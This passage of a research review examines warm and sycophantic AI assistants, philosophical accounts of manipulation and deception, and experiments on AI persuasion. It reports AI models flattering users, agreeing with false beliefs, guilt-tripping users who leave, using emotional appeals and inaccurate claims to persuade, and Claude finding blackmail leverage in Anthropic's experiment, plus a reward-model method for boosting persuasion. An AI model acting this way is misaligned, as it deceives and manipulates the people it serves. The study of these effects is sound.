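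After the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because ratings of the friendly versions had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen. People never found the friendly versions more helpful. Over the month, users of the friendly versions felt 10 points better understood and were 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended. As the weeks passed, users of both versions felt less understood and sadder at parting, and both changes were faster with the friendly versions.

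Kirk and colleagues interpret this using a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. About 23% of participants came to want the conversations more while liking them less. Because ratings fluctuate, some people would be in this group by chance, so the comparison between versions is more informative than the 23%. There was about one more person in the group for every 23 who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal matters.

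Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of friendliness, around λ = 0.5, and the friendliest version put people off. The median model released in 2025 behaved like Llama at λ = 0.28, slightly closer to that peak than to unmodified Llama (λ = 0). Developers had therefore already reached the range in which people become most attached, whether or not they meant to.

The friendly versions also moved users 14 points towards seeing the assistant as a friend instead of a tool, and 5 points towards believing that AI is actually conscious. Even when the assistant had no memory of earlier chats, participants with a friendly version rated it 13 points more personalised than other participants did. Real memory had few effects. Similarly, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found that repeated use did more than personalisation to make people feel close to an assistant.

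### Loneliness and wellbeing

Participants in the month-long trial also filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact at the start and end. Emotional health was the same with the friendly and cold versions (difference 0.00 SD, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). Social health, which included loneliness, differed by 0.04 SD (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10). If friendliness made people less lonely, the benefit was at most about half the size of the modest 0.2 SD effect in the tram example. Mood immediately after a chat was 2.5 points better with the friendly versions, but the advantage shrank over the month.

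These results don't rule out that assistants can relieve loneliness, because everyone in the comparison talked to an AI, and the friendly and cold versions could have helped equally. Kirk and colleagues also followed 1,506 people who had only one conversation, and found that people who had a month of personal conversations were no better off emotionally than those who had just one. A month of talking about politics was associated with better emotional health. However, people weren't randomly assigned to have one conversation or a month of them. The participants were also a cross-section of the public, and those who weren't lonely had little room to improve.

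The evidence of a benefit also has gaps. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an experiment in which people benefited emotionally from talking about their feelings for 25 minutes, whether they believed their partner was a person or an AI. Confiding may therefore help regardless of who seems to be listening, but one conversation can't show whether people are less lonely a month later.

Surveys of committed users are even harder to interpret. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* mentions one in which users of Replika, a companion app, rated their companion as closer than anyone except a family member. People who got nothing from the app had probably stopped using it, and some may have stayed because companion apps can make users feel guilty about leaving.

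The same caution applies to alarming surveys. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) note in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* that people who often have personal conversations with AI tend to be more anxious and depressed, but it is unclear which leads to which. Anxious or depressed people may simply turn to an assistant more often.

### Training for warmth

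Friendliness can also affect an assistant's accuracy. Steering Claude towards "loving" made it more sycophantic, but steering is a laboratory technique. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether ordinary training has a similar effect.

Researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite every reply in a warmer style without changing its meaning or facts. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o. They then asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, all with answers that could be checked.

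The original models got 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and to 11 points when they stated a wrong belief. In the researchers' illustration, a user who feels down says the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

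Several checks support warmth as the cause. When the researchers trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold style, their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so retraining alone doesn't explain the warm models' extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, except for the smallest model on one test. Their replies were shorter, but this accounted for little of the increase in errors. Asking for warmth in the system prompt also raised error rates, though the effect was smaller and less consistent, so a provider could cause some of the problem without any training.

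The rewriting in this experiment was meant to add warmth through empathy, informality and validating language, and a model trained to validate people will naturally agree with them more. Validation can't be the whole explanation, because errors also rose when the user had expressed no opinion. One possible explanation is that people who write warmly tend to avoid contradicting others, and models learn the two habits together. Another is that raters reward warmth even when a reply is wrong.

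Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher don't claim that every way of making a model warmer will make it less accurate. Commercial developers can train for both warmth and accuracy, and messages that combine sadness with a factual mistake may be rare. Companies have also since replaced the models used in the tests. The experiment suggests that developers need to recheck accuracy after changing a model's tone, preferably with questions from users who are upset or mistaken.

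### Advice after a quarrel

People often ask assistants for advice on matters with no answer to look up, such as who was to blame for an argument. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether they behaved badly. Voters had judged every writer in the sample to be in the wrong. Eleven models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

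One Reddit poster hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up and blamed the park. Siding with the poster half the time is hard to defend as impartial advice, even though Reddit voters aren't moral authorities and choosing only posts whose writers they judged to be at fault guarantees that the models will look lenient by comparison.

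Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a sycophantic or a more critical model over eight turns. Those with the sycophantic model felt 25% more in the right, about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, about half a point. The reductions in willingness were larger, at 21% and 28%, when participants only imagined being in someone else's conflict, so people seem harder to sway about conflicts they have lived through.

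In the two experiments with imagined conflicts, the researchers also varied the reply's tone and whether it was attributed to a human or an AI. Neither a friendly tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply significantly changed how far people were swayed. So an AI label can make a reply seem less caring without making its advice less influential. The result for tone also helps explain the danger of warmth training, which changed what the models said as well as how they said it.

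Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in an earlier version of the paper that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person, and that person's point of view, less often than the critical replies did. This may also matter, because somebody who hears only about their own feelings has less reason to apologise. However, the experiments measured intentions immediately after the conversation, not whether people later apologised.

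Newer models may side with users more or less often than these eleven did. The effect on people should change more slowly, because it depends on a reply's content rather than which model wrote it.

### Satisfaction with other people

Friends can correct bad advice if people still talk to them. Ibrahim and colleagues examined this in their three-week trial of sycophantic AI. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Participants with an AI had twelve conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

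The sycophantic version made people feel more understood than the neutral one, and the difference grew over time even though the assistant had no memory of earlier conversations. In human relationships, feeling understood tends to bring other benefits, such as more openness to being wrong. The trial found no such benefits, and participants felt no better understood by the people around them.

They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (a difference of 0.2 SD). But they spent as much time with other people as before.

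Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the assistant raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Participants with the neutral version felt better understood by people than by the AI by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points for those with the sycophantic version. In a separate experiment with 592 people, one sycophantic conversation led participants to expect that being understood by someone close to them would take more effort (0.18 SD) and to feel more strongly that they had already talked the problem through (0.26 SD).

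Taking the user's side in quarrels might instead have made people think less of their friends. The researchers tested this with another 1,099 participants and found no increase in blame after one conversation, although resentment could still build up over several weeks. The drop in satisfaction was small, and satisfaction was a secondary measure in a trial whose topics were chosen to make uncritical support risky. The drop should count as an early sign until a longer study repeats it.

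### Why assistants flatter

People like sycophantic replies despite the risks found in these experiments. Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated such replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that its advice was the most useful.

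A developer who trains on such preferences will tend to get a model that flatters users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher cite the episode as a sign that the trade-off in their experiments also affects real products. The episode shows that a sycophantic update can reach the public, but one case can't establish that warmth caused the sycophancy.

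Letting users choose a personality is unlikely to solve this if most of them choose a flattering one. Asking users for ratings later might help. In the month-long trial, the cold versions became a little more engaging with every session, so a developer would have much less reason to make an assistant friendlier if it collected ratings after twenty conversations instead of after one.

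## Persuasion, nudging, manipulation and deception told apart

Whether GPT-4o manipulated the users it flattered in April 2025 depends on the definition of manipulation. OpenAI says nobody planned the flattery, and only some definitions require manipulation to be planned. Lawmakers also have to choose a definition, since the European Union's AI Act singles out manipulation.

Defining manipulation as any influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion is too broad. Someone who persuades rationally offers reasons and leaves the other person to weigh them. Someone who coerces makes the consequences of refusing so bad that no reasonable person would refuse. Many kinds of influence that nobody minds fall between the two. For example, a candidate who dresses up for a job interview gives the interviewer almost no evidence about what they are like on an ordinary working day, yet the Stanford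 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that it would be odd to call this manipulation.

### Nudges and hypernudges

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the nudge in 2008. *‘Hypernudge’* (Yeung, 2016) quotes their definition of a nudge as any aspect of how choices are presented that predictably changes behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". A cafeteria that puts fruit in front of the chocolate cake nudges customers towards the fruit, though the cake is still there at the same price. A surgeon who says an operation has a 90% survival rate, rather than a 10% death rate, will probably get more patients to agree to it.

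Defenders of nudging argue that some influence is unavoidable, since something has to go at the front of the counter and the surgeon has to mention one figure first. In reply, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a packed underground train. He is bound to bump into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't justify choosing a particular influence for its effect. But the example doesn't show that the surgeon does wrong, because the man harms his rival, while the surgeon may be helping the patient.

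Yeung's hypernudge is a nudge that keeps adjusting to the person. A speed hump slows every vehicle, even an ambulance, whereas Google Maps suggests a route and, if the driver ignores it, suggests another based on the car's current position and live traffic data. Such a system also responds to trends among all its users and sends the company data to use elsewhere. A change at Facebook can reach millions of people at once, while a speed hump affects only one or two vehicles at a time.

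Yeung's description of search engines and social media fits a personal agent at least as well. Suppose a user ignores an agent's offer on Monday morning to compare insurance prices. The agent can record that, try again on payday and start with how much the user would save. The user can refuse every time, and each message on its own looks like an ordinary nudge.

Critics of nudging object that the nudger may have a bad motive, such as steering people towards whatever earns a company the most, and that many nudges exploit errors in people's thinking. Yeung regards such exploitation as disrespectful even when the aim is good. Google Maps is largely free of both problems when it only looks for the fastest route, since drivers choose the destination and can see where they are going. An AI agent that waits until its user is tired before offering insurance could be accused of exploitation, however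 good the insurance is.

### Three accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert in this sense if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. This clearly separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open. Some AI researchers have adopted a similar test. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) calls an AI system manipulative when it secretly influences what users believe, feel or decide to serve a goal they don't know about.

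The philosopher Michael Klenk (2021) thinks manipulation is often perfectly visible. *(Online) manipulation* gives the example of a father who thinks New York is dangerous and keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes there. He hides nothing, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. In another example, a marketing expert approaching 30 sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works but still starts to doubt her plans.

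Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence account makes manipulation depend on the victim's alertness. On that account, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride has not manipulated anyone if the buyer sees through it. That invites governments to train buyers when they should restrain salesmen. The account could be revised to include attempts to hide an influence, which would cover the salesman but not the father, who did not hide his guilt trip. A defender can reply that the daughter was pressured, not manipulated, since she knew what her father was doing and could allow for it. This reply is consistent, but most people would call a guilt trip manipulative.

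Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, instead defines manipulation by the state the manipulator tries to produce. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should fit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these standards. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. The father also manipulates if the guilt he causes is out of proportion to the danger.

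Accounts of manipulation differ on whose standard determines which emotions are appropriate. Noggle uses the influencer's own standard, so a man who sincerely believes that New York is deadly does not manipulate his daughter by frightening her about it. Others use an objective standard. The choice matters a good deal for language models because it is unclear whether a model has any such standard of its own. An objective standard can be applied to its messages whether or not it does.

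Nagging is a harder case for this account. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times gives the parents no false belief and no unsuitable emotion, only a strong wish for quiet. Noggle has since broadened the theory, most recently in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026). On the broader version, pressure is manipulative when it works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which also counts as a mistake. That covers parents who give in while still thinking the phone is a bad idea, but not parents who calmly decide that peace is worth the money.

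Klenk's own account turns on why the influencer chose a particular method. On Klenk's definition, M acts manipulatively towards S if and only if:

- M aims to get S to do, think or feel *b* by some method *m*; and
- M disregards whether *m* reveals to S any reasons there may be for *b*.

A salesman with an excellent car can therefore still manipulate a buyer, if he would have used the same pitch to sell a bad one. The definition also covers parents who distract a toddler instead of explaining, and officials who choose a default because it works better than an explanation. Klenk accepts these results and suspects that such manipulation is often permissible, since the definition is meant to identify manipulation without condemning it. Readers who think "manipulation" implies wrongdoing will find the definition too broad.

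*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) describes an imagined health assistant that looks through a user's recent purchases and writes, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". The user can see that the assistant is trying to shame them, though perhaps not the data behind the attempt. On Noggle's account, the main question is whether shame is a fitting response to ordering a takeaway, and it probably isn't. On Klenk's account, we would need to know whether the assistant wrote the sentence to point out a health risk or because shame changes what people order.

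### The argument that a model cannot manipulate

One argument would clear GPT-4o at once:

1. Manipulating someone requires an intention to influence them.
2. Language models have no intentions.
3. Therefore, language models cannot manipulate anyone.

The conclusion follows, but even if both premises are true, people can still use a model to manipulate users. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) describes one view on which calling an algorithm manipulative is just a loose way of talking about the people who design it. For example, if a provider writes a system prompt telling a companion app to make users feel guilty about leaving, the provider intends the guilt and uses the model as a tool to cause it.

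However, developers do not intend everything their products do. Klenk describes website software that tests several designs and automatically keeps the one that sells most. That design may trick customers, even though the owner only wanted sales and never looked at how it increased them. Training an AI assistant on people's preferences can likewise produce flattery that its developers did not intend.

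On whether manipulation requires intention, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example from the philosopher Kate Manne. Joan sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, and they feel guilty, though she does not consciously intend this. If Joan manipulates her relatives, manipulation does not require conscious intention. Small children also seem able to manipulate adults before they can form complicated plans. But Joan and the children do want something, so these examples support only a weaker requirement than conscious intention.

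The three accounts differ on whether manipulation requires intention. Noggle defines manipulation as intentional influence, as Werner (2024) notes in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, so a model without intentions could not manipulate anyone in Noggle's sense. Defenders of the hidden-influence account generally expect that someone intended to hide the influence. Klenk's account does not require intention. In Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk proposes that an influence is purposeful if it is there because of its effect on people, whether or not anyone intended that effect. A "watch next video" button is purposeful in this sense, since it is there because it keeps people watching. The account still excludes accidental influence, such as a very tall person intimidating others, because nobody is tall for that purpose.

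A trained habit can have a function in this sense. GPT-4o flattered people because flattery had earned approval during training, whether or not they had reason to think well of themselves, so its flattery was manipulative by Klenk's test. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies also made people less willing to apologise after a quarrel. That looks like a side effect rather than a function of the replies, because nothing suggests that training selected them for it.

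Whether models lack intentions depends on what counts as an intention. If it means a conscious plan, nobody has shown that models have any. In a weaker sense, a system has an intention if it chooses methods by their likely results and tries another when one fails. Some evidence suggests that models have intentions in this sense. Smith and colleagues cite studies in which models told only to be persuasive used flattery, emotional appeals and false authority. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude found information in a set of emails, on its own, that it could use as leverage.

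The model may only have been continuing a story in which a character schemes. That wouldn't help the executive who received the threat, and a character's aims can shape a message as well as an author's can. One manipulative reply isn't enough to tell whether the model has an aim or just a habit of phrasing. A more informative test would be to block one tactic and see whether the model turns to another that serves the same end.

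The argument therefore succeeds only with a demanding notion of intention, and by that standard Joan is innocent too. It is stronger as an argument about whom to blame. If a model has no intentions, complaints should go to the people who trained and deployed it, who may have been careless even if they planned nothing. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law can treat AI conduct as intentional for particular purposes without making the system a legal person, so courts need not wait for philosophers to agree about machine minds.

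### The argument that emotional language deceives

A similar argument applies to an assistant that writes "I'm so sorry" to someone whose dog has died:

1. To express a feeling is to assert that one has it.
2. The assistant has no feelings, so its assertion is false.
3. Making a false assertion about oneself deceives the listener.
4. Therefore, the assistant deceives the user.

The third premise is the weakest. Deceiving people means getting them to believe something false or, on a narrower definition, doing so on purpose. A user who takes "I'm so sorry" as politeness from a piece of software has not acquired a false belief, but other users may. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, the friendly versions moved users slightly towards believing that AI is conscious. If those users are wrong, the same sentence could deceive one reader and not another. On the narrower definition, deception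 also depends on whether a model can intend anything.

One reply is that people often express feelings by convention, without asserting anything. "I'm sorry for your loss" acknowledges a death, much as "Yours sincerely" ends a letter, and a bank clerk who writes the condolence to a customer's widow may feel nothing in particular. This reply works well for brief condolences but hardly applies to "I couldn't stop thinking about you last night", which no convention requires and which sounds like a report of what happened.

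A chatbot that gives the wrong dose of paracetamol misleads its reader, and a sentence about feelings can mislead in the same way. This holds even on the more radical view that chatbots don't assert anything. Monti argues in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* that they are not proper communicative agents in the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's sense, because they adapt to what users type without reflecting on the norms they follow. It might follow that a chatbot cannot claim a feeling sincerely or insincerely.

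One defence of an assistant's emotional language treats it as fiction, since the assistant persona is a character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that playing on people's emotions is not wrong at all in drama, and nobody accuses an actor of lying for weeping on stage. But theatregoers know when the play has started, whereas an assistant uses the same voice to say that it cares and to give tax advice that users are supposed to act on. The defence works for a romance that the user asked the assistant to play out, but it is much less convincing when an agent sends an unprompted message saying that it has been worried.

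Functional emotions are a reason to question the premise that the assistant has no feelings. Representations of "sad" and "loving" were active in Claude just before it wrote a condolence. If "sorry" referred only to a state like that, the condolence would be roughly true. But most people mean more by the word. Claude also uses the same representations for the emotions of users and fictional characters, so their activity does not show whose sorrow they represent.

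Still, some sentences could be checked on the functional reading. "I missed you while you were away" implies a state that lasted between conversations. A chatbot that does no processing while the user is away has no such state, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting mood in Claude even within a single conversation. The sentence would therefore be false on the functional reading too, which makes it harder to defend than "I'm so sorry", though developers could produce both by training a chatbot for warmth.

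Emotional language might be objectionable even when it deceives nobody. The political theorist Keith Dowding has proposed conditions for persuasion in a democracy which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rule out appeals to emotions that the persuader doesn't share. If assistants feel nothing, this condition would rule out every emotional appeal they make, even one urging a frightened user to call an ambulance. That is too strict for ordinary life, but more plausible for politics, where an assistant could stir up anger about a tax that doesn't affect it.

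### Five test cases

The definitions are easier to compare on fixed examples:

- **Reminder.** An agent texts at the hour its user chose: "Time for your blood pressure tablet. I'd hate you to have another bad week."
- **Preselected option.** An agent fills in a flight booking with travel insurance already ticked, in plain view, because more people buy it that way.
- **Goodbye.** A user says good night, and a companion app replies: "Leaving already? I'll just sit here on my own."
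- **One-sided evidence.** A user asks about heat pumps. The assistant gives four accurate points in favour and leaves out two against, because its provider sells heat pumps and has told it to.
- **Sales pitch.** An agent writes: "You told me your back hurts, so I picked this mattress. The shop pays us if you buy it."

| Case | Nudge or hypernudge | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Indifference to reasons | Deception |
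|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nudge; hypernudge if it adapts to past responses | No | No, if the concern fits the risk | Depends on why the agent uses warmth | Only if the user believes that the agent worries |
| Preselected option | Nudge; hypernudge if personal data set the default | Disputed: the tick is visible, its pull may not be | Only if the user misjudges the insurance | Yes | No, unless the tick looks like advice |
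| Goodbye | Doubtful: it applies pressure | No | Yes, the guilt is unwarranted | Yes, if it is there to keep the user talking | Yes, if the user believes that the app is lonely |
| One-sided evidence | Nudge by selection of information | Yes, if the omission is hard to discover | Yes, if the user becomes overconfident | Unclear: it reveals real reasons to buy | Yes, if a false overall impression is enough |
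| Sales pitch | Hypernudge if it keeps adapting | No | No, if the mattress suits the user | Depends on why the agent mentions the back pain | No |

The accounts of manipulation differ most clearly on the goodbye example. The user can see what the reply is doing, so the influence isn't hidden, but it makes them feel guilty about leaving software that may not be hurt when they go. Anyone who thinks the reply is obviously manipulative has a reason to reject the view that manipulation must be hidden.

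When the evidence is one-sided, the accounts' verdicts are almost reversed. The omission is hidden, and the user may end up too confident. But Klenk's definition concerns reasons *for* buying the heat pump, and the assistant gives four good ones. By that test, an enthusiast who passed on the same four points because they were good reasons would not be manipulating the user, but a provider that would have used any text that sold heat pumps would be. The definition seems to need a further condition about reasons against, or a good deal of skilful propaganda will not count as manipulation.

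The seemingly harmless reminder resembles a medical ethics case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. A doctor makes clear that refusing a drug would be upsetting, and the patient, though unconvinced, takes it to keep the relationship pleasant. Some ethicists call this manipulation by pressure. A user who takes the tablet to avoid a bad week is responding to a health reason, but a user who takes it to avoid disappointing the agent is in the patient's position, even though both read the same text.

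Wording alone therefore does little to show whether a message is manipulative. Klenk's example, "you promised to give it to me!", can be part of a guilt trip or a fair complaint. To apply the hidden-influence test, a researcher needs to know what users noticed and what they could have found out. For the faulty-states test, the researcher also has to compare what users came to believe or feel with the facts. The indifference test requires evidence about why the system produces such messages. That evidence may be in the system prompt, the training data or the results of the provider's own experiments, and outsiders rarely see any of these.

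The remedies differ too. Telling users about the heat-pump business would remove much of the hidden influence, but labeling the goodbye message "this reply is designed to keep you here" might not stop users from feeling guilty. For this reason Klenk opposes definitions that simply join several tests with "or". Other philosophers doubt that all manipulation shares one defining feature, and prefer to name the particular feature that makes an influence suspect. Naming the feature seems better for measuring AI systems, since a total count of "manipulative" replies could mix concealed omissions with open pleading.

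We can't tell whether an influence is wrong just from which of these labels fits it. On one view, described as plausible in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, manipulation is presumed wrong, but that presumption can disappear in some settings and be outweighed in others. A friend might use a guilt trip to stop someone from returning to an abusive partner, and we could think the friend was right while wishing an honest conversation had been enough. A patient who asked the agent to nag about the tablets has little reason to complain when it does, but one who asked only for an alarm at eight o'clock might reasonably object to emotional pressure, even if it worked.

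## How well AI persuades when the conversation is about the disputed issue

How well an influence works is a separate question from whether it is manipulative. In most experiments on how well AI persuades, a person and an AI spend several minutes discussing one issue, such as a tax or a conspiracy theory, and the AI is instructed to argue for one side. Current models change many people's answers in these conversations and do so better than expert human persuaders, though most of the change fades within months.

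### Conspiracy theories and debates

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later. Many psychologists had expected evidence to make little difference, because they thought such beliefs met emotional needs.

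Later trials support the finding. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an average reduction in belief of 0.45 SD across nine trials. With a difference of that size, a random person who had discussed the theory with an AI would be less convinced of it than a random person from the comparison group about 62% of the time.

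*Just the Facts* (2026) combined a new trial with two from 2024, for a total of 2,594 people. Belief, measured from 0 to 100, fell about 2 points further for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. At that rate, belief would have fallen about 12 points more among the most trusting people than among the least trusting. Researchers can't assign trust at random, so trusting people may also differ in other ways.

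The method works for falsehoods too. Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

The other early result, from Salvi and colleagues' *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), concerned tailoring. In the study, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received a few facts about the participant, such as age, gender and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than human opponents in 64% of the comparisons that were not ties. Without them, its advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. Much larger experiments have since found that tailoring adds little, although this result had seemed to confirm a common fear that AI would persuade people by fitting its arguments to their profiles.

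### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes to a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. In the average condition, participants moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than people who had no persuasive conversation. Among those who had started out opposed, the difference was 15.2 points.

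Conversation itself made the models more persuasive. Participants who talked to GPT-4o were persuaded 41% more than those who only read a 200-word message it wrote. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%.

Larger models persuaded better, but size mattered less than post-training. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for pretraining adds an estimated 1.6 points, and a hundredfold increase adds 3.2. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, although they were the same size and OpenAI had changed only the post-training. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was trying to make the newer version more persuasive.

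Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues then trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion, rather than whether raters would like it. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This made two open Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. The smaller one, which can run on a laptop, went from shifting opinions by about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Developers' safeguards on their largest models therefore offer limited protection, because a determined campaign could download a small model and use the same method.

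Choosing the reply with the largest predicted shift out of 12 gained commercial models only 0.6 points, possibly because their replies to the same message are too similar. If the predicted shifts follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of the 12 will be about 1.6σ above the average, so a smaller σ means a smaller gain. Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added only 0.3 points, which could be due to chance.

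### Tailoring

The same experiments tested several ways of tailoring the model's messages to each participant. In the simplest, the model received the participant's initial rating and written explanation of it. In others, training also used nine facts about each person, including age, gender, ideology and party. Tailoring added 0.4 points on average (95% interval 0.2 to 0.6), and no method added more than 1 point.

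The small effect is hard to reconcile with the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, but the newer estimate comes from far more people and several methods. The effect may be small because people state their objections as they talk, so a model without a profile can still answer the points that matter to them. Knowing that somebody is a 45-year-old Conservative adds little once they have explained why they oppose a wealth tax.

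The result covers political arguments tailored using short profiles. A personal agent with years of its user's email has access to much more information, including whom the user trusts and when money is tight. None of these experiments tested a model with that kind of information. Tailoring may also matter more for purchases or financial advice, where the right choice depends on a person's circumstances.

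### The number of claims

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies, including telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens before arguing. The most successful prompt was to supply facts and evidence. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt simply to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt.

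Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between all the experimental conditions, and for 75% among commercial models. This doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, because prompting a model for evidence also changes the length and structure of its replies and how authoritative they sound, and the researchers didn't vary these separately.

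Telling a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave four commercial models the same information prompt and found no overall advantage over a plain instruction to persuade. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 did slightly better with the information prompt, but GPT-4.1 did clearly worse, shifting 12.7% of people instead of 17.1%. A model that already argues from evidence may gain little from being told to, though that wouldn't explain why GPT-4.1 became less persuasive.

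### What persuasion costs in accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 claims from their experiments, and it rated 81% as accurate. They had first confirmed that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

However, accuracy fell where persuasion rose. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under other prompts. That version was also more persuasive than its predecessor and about 13 percentage points less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that a campaign combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training they had tested would move people 15.9 points. People would read about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% (six or seven) would be inaccurate. In the average condition, they read 5.6 claims, of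 which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

False claims don't seem to persuade better than true ones. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, the number of false ones wasn't related to persuasion. Telling a large Llama model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive either, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A more likely explanation for the loss of accuracy is that a model pushed to produce more and more evidence runs out of facts it can state reliably and adds claims that only sound right.

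If so, developers may be able to avoid some of the loss. Training the open models to imitate persuasive conversations made their claims 4.9 percentage points more accurate and no less persuasive. But developers can't count on users to notice errors. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people whether their conversation partner had lied or made things up. Their answers were almost unrelated to the actual share of false claims (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

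### Debaters, canvassers and advertisements

Early comparisons of AI with human persuaders were inconclusive. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies that found AI about as persuasive as people on average, though results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether there was a conversation. Most of the human persuaders in such studies were online workers with no particular skill.

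Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited stronger human persuaders. In their first three experiments, British participants chatted about one of ten policies with either a person or an AI, without being told which. The control group discussed something non-political with an AI. The human persuaders included four world champions in competitive debating and fundraisers who had held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best persuaders in each group, except the ordinary panel members, could win up to £1,000.

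| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of an online panel | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
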